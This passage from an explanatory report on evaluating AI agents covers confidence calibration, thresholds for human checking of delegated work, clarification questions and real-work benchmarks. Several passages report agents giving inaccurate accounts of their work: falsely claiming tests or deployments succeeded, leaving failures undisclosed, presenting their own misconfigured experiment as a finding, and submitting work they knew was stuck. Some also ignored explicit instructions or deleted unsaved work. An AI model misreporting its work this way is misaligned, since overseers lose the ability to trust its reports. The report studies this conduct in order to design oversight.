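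Some of the overconfidence may come from broken tasks, which OpenAI estimates make up roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro. But even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the agents failed all of them, their success rates on the other 70 would be only 50%, 31% and 39%. If the average predictions stayed the same on those 70 tasks, predictions made after an ordinary review would still be 22 to 46 percentage points too high, and those made after looking for bugs would be 8 to 31 points too high.

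### Less information and slightly better ranking

All three models ranked tasks by their chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, although one would expect an agent to judge a finished patch more accurately than an unstarted task. One agent initially gave a browser task a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting, which it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

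The evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. None of the differences is statistically significant. Even with no real effect, three independent comparisons would all point the same way one time in four. The study shows that seeing the finished patch gave no large improvement.

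Estimates made during the work were no better at warning of failure. Between the 25% and 75% marks, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. But the estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, so stopping runs when confidence dropped would have stopped both kinds. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first two marks.

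### Looking for bugs, or just subtracting

Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, a patch that was meant to add a missing field to a list in a library catalogue failed. In an ordinary review, the agent estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. When asked to look for bugs, it found that another function would still leave the field out of the result, and estimated 25%. The bug-hunting review was longer and cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

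Such a prompt may lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, which improves discrimination, or it may lower all estimates equally, which only improves calibration. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12). Gemini's fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, but neither difference is statistically significant.

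*Platt scaling* is an easier way to reduce the estimates uniformly. It fits a curve to past estimates and outcomes, which converts each estimate into a corrected one. For GPT, it reduced the ordinary review's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug hunt's ECE was 0.30. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. When the original estimates carry little information, the correction mostly moves them all towards the average success rate, and the result is close to that of the forecaster who always states 65%. An evaluator who knows only that a supplier's ECE is 0.01 can't tell whether its confidence estimates are useful.

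### Earlier results, and a disagreement about doubt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested GPT, Claude and Llama models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Before attempting the tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at telling them apart, except within the Claude family.

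Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the estimates affect decisions. They offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. Each model could solve half of the tasks it was offered, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their estimates, which suggests that the stated figures reflect something that also guides behaviour. But because the estimates were too high, the models accepted too many contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half and was making a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

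In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell. The two studies used different models and also asked for the estimates differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to review a partial transcript and consider, among other things, whether it showed signs of confusion. An outside reviewer with those instructions may well find more to doubt, but this is a guess because neither study tested these differences separately.

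Both studies found that estimates made during the work predict the outcome poorly, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) found the same on long web searches. Halfway through, a Qwen3.5 agent's average confidence was 77%, but it succeeded in only 31% of runs. Its confidence predicted the outcome poorly until close to the end. It made little difference whether the researchers asked for the figure alongside each tool call, within the agent's own text or in a separate call after each step.

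### Models from the second half of 2026

More recent tests still find overconfidence, but its size varies widely between models. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone, and compared the predictions with the results of 32 attempts per task. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, all three overestimated by slightly more, because their predictions fell less than their success rates did. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

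Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested agents three times on each of 41 questions about a collection of financial documents. Given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, and was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, which matched its average confidence in them. The expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the published confidence groups, is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5. Fable 5 was less well calibrated when it stated 80% to 89% confidence, getting 13 of 20 answers right.

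The grader in this study marked some correct answers wrong because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest. In tests where the relevant files were mixed with many others, six models gave 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence. Sánchez's provisional correction for the grading errors lowered that share to about 50%.

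*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, using simulated household robots. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, attempted 100 tasks, from waving to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the robot drop something. In one run, the robot dropped a piece of bread, which was visible on the floor. The model concluded from the empty hand that the robot had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence.

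Here the model stated how confident it was that its own report was right, not that the task had succeeded, so it could be 95% confident that it had met only one of two requirements. After the work, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.86. These AUROCs are well above those Kaddour and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that newer models judge themselves better. The questions were different, and mixing trivial and difficult tasks makes it easier to rank reports by how likely they are to be right.

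Rescaling also reduced Gemini's ECE from 0.20 to 0.0003 when the model reported whether its last action had made progress. The limitation was again that all the corrected figures fell into a single group close to the average accuracy. The AUROC for these reports was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Princeton University's reliability tracker measured change over time by running older and newer models on the same tasks, which none of these three studies did. It found that calibration has improved noticeably, and this is better evidence of progress than any comparison between separate studies.

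### Testing the refund agent

An agent that rarely fails can easily be well calibrated even if its stated confidence is of little use. If the refund agent succeeds 95% of the time and always states 100%, its ECE is only 0.05, better than almost every agent described above. But the clerk can't use that confidence to find the 5% of cases that fail. The shop should therefore look at AUROC first, then correct the calibration if it needs accurate percentages.

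AUROC, like the silent-failure share, is hard to measure because a good agent produces few failures. If five of 100 test runs fail and the observed AUROC is 0.7, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the confidence figures could be useless or very good. With 50 failures and 50 successes, the interval would be about 0.6 to 0.8. The shop could collect more failures by adding difficult requests, but mixing very easy and very hard requests would inflate AUROC. It is safer to calculate it separately for each kind of request, such as ordinary refunds and late claims.

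The shop should use the same wording and timing in the test as in daily work, since changing either can alter the figures. If it rescales the figures, it should fit the correction on some requests and measure the result on others. It should also compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast, which takes one line of arithmetic and would have revealed the weakness of all three coding agents. It has to redo any correction after each update, as with the audit of the grader.

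## Deciding which tasks to hand over and which to check

The cost rule gives one answer for a whole kind of task, so the shop checks either every refund or none. If the agent's confidence helps predict whether a refund is correct, the shop can save money by using it to decide which refunds to check.

### A threshold for each refund

For a single refund, *p* in the cost rule becomes the probability that this refund succeeded. Skipping the check pays when (1 − *p*) × *s* × (*L* − *R*) is below *C*, so the refund can go unchecked if *p* is above

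*p*\* = 1 − *C* / (*s* × (*L* − *R*)).

At the earlier prices, a check costs $20 and a silent failure costs $900 more than a disclosed one. The threshold is then 95.6% for an agent that leaves half of its failures undisclosed, and 88.9% for one that leaves a fifth undisclosed. It depends heavily on the stakes:

| Extra cost of a silent failure (*L* − *R*) | Threshold at *s* = 0.5 | Threshold at *s* = 0.2 |
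|---|---|---|
| $30 | Never check | Never check |
| $200 | 80% | 50% |
| $900 | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| $5,000 | 99.2% | 98% |

In the first row, a check costs more than it saves on average, even for a refund that has certainly failed. One cutoff for all refunds would therefore waste checks on small payments and miss too many errors in large ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a similar formula, which also accounts for errors that remain after a review. If the shop's clerk misses one silent failure in five, the 95.6% threshold falls to 94.4%.

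If the shop decides whether to check a refund only after the agent has reported it as done, any failure is silent, so *s* is 1. In that case, *p* is the claim precision for similar refunds, and the threshold rises to 97.8%.

### Converting stated confidence into a probability

An agent that states 99% confidence for every refund clears most of these thresholds even on the refunds it gets wrong. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too confident, and Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1 was too on shopping, household and web tasks. Its calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 and was always due to overconfidence. Before using the formula, the shop has to replace each stated figure with the share of past refunds with a similar figure that the agent got right.

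Those past refunds must be of the same kind. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents' stated confidence averaged 89% for both "yes" and "no" answers, but 86% of the "yes" answers were right, compared with 66% of the "no" answers. When the agents answered that the evidence was medically ambiguous, their confidence averaged 80%, but only 34% of those answers were right.

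The same problem could affect the shop. Suppose that when the agent states at least 95% confidence, it succeeds on 98% of ordinary refunds and 80% of late claims. If late claims are a tenth of the total, the combined success rate is 96.2%, just above the 95.6% threshold. The shop would stop checking all of these refunds, even though the agent fails on one in five of the late claims.

### Risk–coverage curves

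A risk–coverage curve shows how much of an agent's work the shop could leave unchecked if it relied on the agent's confidence. The evaluator sorts past tasks from most to least confident, accepts the top share without a check, and plots the failure rate among the accepted tasks (the *risk*) against the share accepted (the *coverage*). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given how bad an error would be compared with declining.

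The table shows two hypothetical agents that each handle 1,000 refunds and fail on 50. The first ranks its refunds poorly (AUROC 0.57) and the second ranks them well (0.80).

| Coverage | Poor ranking: failures in this fifth | Poor ranking: risk | Good ranking: failures in this fifth | Good ranking: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 3.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 8 | 3.8% | 2 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 10 | 4.2% | 4 | 1.2% |
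| 80% | 12 | 4.6% | 10 | 2.1% |
| 100% | 13 | 5.0% | 33 | 5.0% |

If half of the failures in each fifth are silent, checking a fifth costs $4,000 and saves $450 per failure, so it pays when the fifth contains at least nine failures. For the poorly ranked refunds, the shop should check the bottom three fifths. This saves a net $3,750 compared with checking nothing, while checking everything saves a net $2,500. For the well-ranked refunds, the shop should check only the bottom two fifths, which saves a net $11,350. Weak discrimination leaves little to gain from choosing which refunds to check, because the refunds that look safe fail almost as often as the rest.

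The risk figure can be misleading when choosing the cutoff because it averages over all the refunds above the cutoff, which makes those near it look safer than they are. With good ranking, the top 80% of refunds have a failure rate of only 2.1%, well below the 4.4% above which checking is worthwhile. But the last fifth added to that group fails 5% of the time. The threshold applies to refunds near the cutoff, so the clerk should check that fifth.

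Some models are good at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.3% over 1,218 answers, 2.6% in the most confident 80%, and no errors in the most confident 35%. However, that model answered single questions, and the agents in the clinical audit did much worse. Their AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.71, and no agent was right more than 84% of the time on the half of cases where it was most confident. An organisation with the shop's costs could not leave that half unchecked.

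Even modest differences in ranking can affect how many cases people have to review. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 72.8%. Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76% correct after human review, assuming that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. To reach that target, people had to review 29.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4. Better ranking did not always mean less review, because some agents used only a few confidence levels, which left few possible cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and the only cutoff that met the requirements sent every case to a person.

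### An agent trained to predict its own outcome

Developers can try to train better discrimination into an agent. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated how likely the whole attempt was to succeed, from 0 to 100. It made six attempts at each training task, and the result of each attempt served as the correct answer for every forecast made during it.

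The basic reward for a forecast *c* was 1 minus its Brier score. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. The model therefore gains nothing from exaggeration. Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, each with a small extra term that affected how widely the forecasts spread.

After training, the agent's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Training it only to write forecasts in the right format left the error at 0.43. But much of the improvement came from learning that most runs fail. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average forecast of its chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

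Discrimination also improved, but by less. In the first three steps of a run, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these early steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Difficulty, position and foresight

A forecast can rank successes above failures for three different reasons:

- **Task difficulty.** The agent recognises which tasks are easy.
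- **Position in the run.** Failed runs last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure.
- **Foresight.** The agent can tell that this attempt is going better than another attempt at the same task.

Hathidara separated the effects of task difficulty and step position by changing which steps to compare. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes the effect of position.

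Position turned out to be a strong predictor. Over all steps in ALFWorld, simply counting steps gave an AUROC of at least 0.82, higher than the agent's forecasts achieved before or after training. In a separate experiment, Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs from ALFWorld, the text adventure TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. A formula that knew only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained forecasts in two of the three:

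| AUROC | Forecasts before training | Forecasts after training | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The trained forecasts still contained some information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed everything those two could explain, the forecasts' AUROCs were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

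In the live ALFWorld runs, the gain came from recognising difficult tasks earlier. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Foresight did not detectably improve, although only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts to compare. It did improve in the first few steps of live TextWorld runs, but the experiment could not show whether the forecasting reward or better formatting was the cause.

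The three abilities help with different decisions. An agent that recognises difficult tasks would help the shop choose which requests to delegate. This would work for the all-or-nothing agent, because it always fails on the same tasks. The hit-or-miss agent fails at random, so only foresight would show which refunds to check. If the signal mainly reflects how many steps the agent has taken, the shop can get the same information by counting them.

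It is not yet known whether the method works for the agents that companies use. These experiments used a small model in text simulations, with one training run for each version of the reward in ALFWorld. A 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance, and in live WebShop runs the agent succeeded too rarely to support any conclusion. The ALFWorld agent also failed four times out of five. Finding the failures of an agent that succeeds 95% of the time is a different problem, because there are far fewer of them to learn from.

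### Handing a request back

The shop can also let the agent pass a request to a clerk, who does the refund by hand for $100. For an agent that reports success every time, the average costs are:

- (1 − *p*) × $1,000 if nobody checks the refund,
- $20 + (1 − *p*) × $100 if a clerk checks it, and
- $100 if a clerk does it by hand.

Letting the agent do the refund unchecked is cheapest when *p* is above 97.8%, and doing it by hand is cheapest when *p* is below 20%. Between those values, the agent should do the refund and a clerk should check it. The 90% threshold in the discussion of guessing applied to a shop that had no way to check.

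The shop can make the agent hand a request back when its confidence is too low, or the agent can choose to do so itself. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes the two because the shop can move its cutoff at any time, whereas the agent's choice comes from its training. Either way, an evaluator can score hand-backs by letting the agent finish those requests on a copy of the database. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) made a similar comparison for questions that models had declined to answer, and found that under one policy the model would have got only 31% of them wrong. At the shop's prices, letting the agent handle such requests and checking the results would cost about $51 each, less than doing them all by hand.

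### Necessary and unnecessary questions

Sometimes a question is enough. If a customer has bought two kettles and wants a refund for "the kettle", the agent should ask which one. To test this, an evaluator removes necessary information from some requests, leaves others complete, and counts how often the agent asks. *Recall* is the share of incomplete requests where it asked, and *precision* is the share of its questions that were necessary. F1 combines the two:

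F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The evaluator should count only questions that the agent asks someone. *AM-Bench* (2026) excludes doubts that appear only in the agent's private reasoning, and it does not count stopping without a result as a question.

Matsnev made half the tasks incomplete in versions of WebShop and ALFWorld, for example by leaving out a product's colour or where to put an object. Five models rated how incomplete each request was, separately from their confidence in the next action, and had to ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5. This gave a higher F1 than two methods that used a single confidence score on nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Average task success was lower, at 27.0% compared with 28.6% for the simplest method, possibly because the extra instructions distracted the models from the task.

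The F1 scores are less impressive when compared with the score of an agent that always asks. When half of the requests are incomplete, such an agent has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.46 in WebShop. GPT-OSS-120B made the right choice on only 21% of the WebShop tasks, while choosing at random would have been right on about 50%.

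F1 also gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp and GPT-OSS-120B both scored 0.72 in ALFWorld. Out of 100 requests, half of them incomplete, DeepSeek would miss about 4 necessary questions and ask about 32 unnecessary ones, while GPT-OSS would miss about 14 and ask about 15 unnecessary ones. If a missed question costs $100 and an unnecessary one $5, the mistakes would cost about $520 for DeepSeek and $1,430 for GPT-OSS. A shop should therefore count the two kinds separately and use its own estimate of what each costs.

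The cutoff for asking does not carry over between models either. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's recall in ALFWorld fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's recall rose slightly and its precision rose from 59% to 80%.

Agents may do worse when they discover only partway through a task that information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five such gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague about them. Unnecessary questions lowered the score, so an agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would get an F1 of only 14.5%.

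On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for missing details. It resolved 61% of those gaps. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86% to 17%, and it resolved 23% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, none of the four models tested solved more than 10% when it had to ask. Success rates would be higher in work where some details don't matter, because these tasks required the agent to resolve every gap. In many of its failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. For those runs, a rule requiring the agent to hand the task back when in doubt might have helped more than better detection of missing information.

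### How a threshold goes wrong

A threshold can become wrong even if the agent doesn't change. In the earlier example, the refunds with at least 95% stated confidence had a combined success rate of 96.2%. If late claims rise from 10% to 30% of requests after the holidays, the rate drops to 92.6%, below the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues treat a threshold as valid only for the agent, tools and mix of cases that they tested, and would repeat the test if any of these changed materially.

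The cost of checking can change too. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that a reviewer who checks one result delays everything else in the queue. If the clerk is so busy that each check effectively costs $40, the threshold at *s* = 0.5 falls from 95.6% to 91.1%. The shop should then let more refunds through unchecked or hire another clerk.

Overestimating an agent's reliability usually leads to greater losses than underestimating it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled a reviewer who decides how long to check based on the expected error rate. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses nearly five times as much as one who thinks they are ten times more common, provided errors are common enough that both would check. Lijo also had an AI model check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times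 rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment was small and used a single model as the reviewer, so the percentage may not apply to people.

Cutoffs based on few cases tend to look better than they are, because the one that did best in the test probably did so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues chose cutoffs on 375 cases and tested them on 375 others, across a range of targets. A cutoff passed if the new cases supported the target with 95% confidence. Only 46% of the cutoffs that had just met their target passed, compared with 95% of those chosen with a safety margin of five percentage points. The stricter cutoffs also sent more cases to human reviewers, who were assumed to have a 90% success rate. A shop has even less evidence about failures, because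 375 refunds at a 95% success rate contain only about 19. To show that refunds at one confidence level succeed more than 95.6% of the time, it needs about 66 of them without a failure.

Finally, the average cost of a silent failure can hide rare but very large losses. Chatrath and colleagues suggest an additional limit on the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst cases. An agent that loses $1,000 in 2% of refunds and one that loses $20,000 in 0.1% both lose an average of $20 per refund. In the worst 1% of refunds, however, the first loses an average of $1,000 and the second $2,000. But a test of 375 refunds has only about four in its worst 1%, and it would probably include no $20,000 loss.

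The shop can instead use the formula to find which refunds to check whatever confidence the agent states. If its records can't support a success rate above 98% at any confidence level, then at *s* = 0.5 a check always pays when a silent failure would cost over $2,000 more than a disclosed one. A clerk should check those refunds before the money leaves the account.

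## Comparing test results with delegated work in use

The thresholds for checking refunds are based on the assumption that the agent succeeds as often on real requests as it did in the test, but it may do worse or better.

### Why results at work differ from test results

Test instructions are usually complete, but someone who delegates a real task tends to leave out what colleagues already know, such as a promise made to a regular customer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines public records of software developers working with coding agents. In 27% of the problems found, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the developer had left something important out of the request. For example, an agent asked for pagination might build a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.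 Real work also includes plans, designs and other results that are hard to verify. Test designers tend to avoid these because every test task needs a grader.

On the other hand, users correct agents, let them try again, and learn which tasks suit agents. Feedback seems to matter a lot on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

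A shop that wants to know how well an agent works without supervision should score the first result the agent reports, before a clerk corrects anything, because an unsupervised agent won't have that help.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the finished work of a professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

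The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare this with the professional's work and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy it and still fall short of professional standards. They used an overall judgement instead, and evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time.

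In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 230 projects scored, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six percentage points, so Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be chance. A client who used all of Fable 5.2's work without checking it would still be using unacceptable work on almost six projects in ten.

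The index leaves out some of the difficulties of real work. The freelancers who had done the projects supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers made sure these contained enough information, so agents never had to work out what a vague brief meant. The researchers also excluded projects that required talking to people, such as interviews or client meetings, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

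In other ways, the test is harder than ordinary freelancing. A client would normally ask for changes to a disappointing first version, but the agent gets no feedback. The agent also has to match work that a professional completed successfully, which another freelancer given the same brief might not always manage.

For decisions about supervision, the index's main omission is the agent's own report of its work. An agent that delivers half an animation and admits it gets the same score as one that delivers the same half and calls it finished, so the index provides no estimate of *s*. The index may also miss hidden errors, because evaluators have a fixed time for each project and would notice a broken file more easily than a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet. The automation rate gives a $200 project the same weight as a $10,000 one, although the researchers report the dollar value of completed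 projects separately.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores the results against the criteria Epoch uses for its employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

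Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted them, so the 65% is not a success rate. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake would have been hard to notice from the report alone, and a manager who read only the conclusions would have been misled about the models.

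In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although those two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. A high rank on a general index is therefore weak evidence that a model can be handed a particular job.

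The results are less discouraging than they seem, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. When an organisation keeps removing solved tasks from a test, the results can continue to show that no model is good enough even as the organisation delegates more work.

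### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies can also measure success on the tasks their staff delegate. OpenAI did this for its researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The table gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
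|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

These figures are estimates because nobody graded every task by hand. In the September analysis, an AI agent classified sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a human would need for the task. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the September figures may not be directly comparable with the November ones.

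Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort the success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier finds 46 successes and 54 failures but cannot decide about another 25. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The undecided tasks are probably the hardest to verify, so they may differ from the rest. A classifier may also count a task as successful because the researcher accepted the result, even if it contains an unnoticed error.

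The choice of tasks matters even more. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more of those tasks. If monitoring made up a tenth of the delegated tasks and serving code the rest, the two rates above would give an overall success rate of 30%. If the researchers then split their requests evenly between the two, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own figures, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise. To separate these two effects, a company could save a sample of the tasks from March and run the October agent on copies.

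For the decision to delegate, though, good task selection is a real benefit. The 46% figure covers the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate. Results might be worse if another company's staff chose tasks less well, or if the same researchers had to delegate everything.

The October result also looks low compared with measured time horizons. The illustrative agent with a 10-hour horizon would be predicted to succeed on 74% of three-hour tasks. Part of the difference may arise because METR measures a task by the time a newcomer would take. If OpenAI's three hours are for a researcher who knows the project, a newcomer might need nine, which would lower the prediction to 52%.

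### Problems that users complain about

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass with the same model removed nearly half of these because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

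Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. For example, an agent might claim that tests or a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that they had not. Only violating an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. Some episodes involved more than one problem.

The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers raised, so it is neither the share of sessions with a false report nor the silent-failure share. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* used conversations from one of the same two collections and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of sampled reports. Its figure is higher because its annotators checked the records without waiting for anyone to complain. The two studies count different things, but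 a large gap in this direction would be expected if developers overlook many false claims.

A complaint appears in the records only if the user notices the problem before the session ends and writes about it. Users often don't notice silent failures. When agents in the tests by Smyth and colleagues left a file review incomplete, 80% of their reports did not disclose the gap, so a user who relied on the report would not have known to complain. Other users notice an error and fix it themselves without mentioning it.

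*SWE-chat* (2026), one of the collections that Tang and colleagues used, also measures how much agent-written code survives into the final version. This detects when users rewrite code without comment, but it counts code with an unnoticed error as a success. The survival rate rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in the September release. The agents may not have improved by that much, because the September release had more than three times as many sessions and a smaller share of them came from Claude Code.

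In a shop, complaints would also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably complain, but one who receives $40 the shop did not owe probably won't.

The trend in complaints is also hard to interpret. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate self-reports could still have become less common if other problems declined faster.

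In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting unsaved work. However, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity ratings only 64% of the time. More importantly, these developers were watching, and the same agents could do much more damage if nobody were there to object. In 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. It corrected itself without prompting in 3%.

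### Autonomy granted and autonomy deserved

People are giving agents more freedom. Claude led 26% of the work in Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It covers only Anthropic's staff, but the company's Economic Index of September 2025 found a similar shift among users of its chat app, Claude.ai, who delegated a whole task in 39% of conversations, up from 27%.

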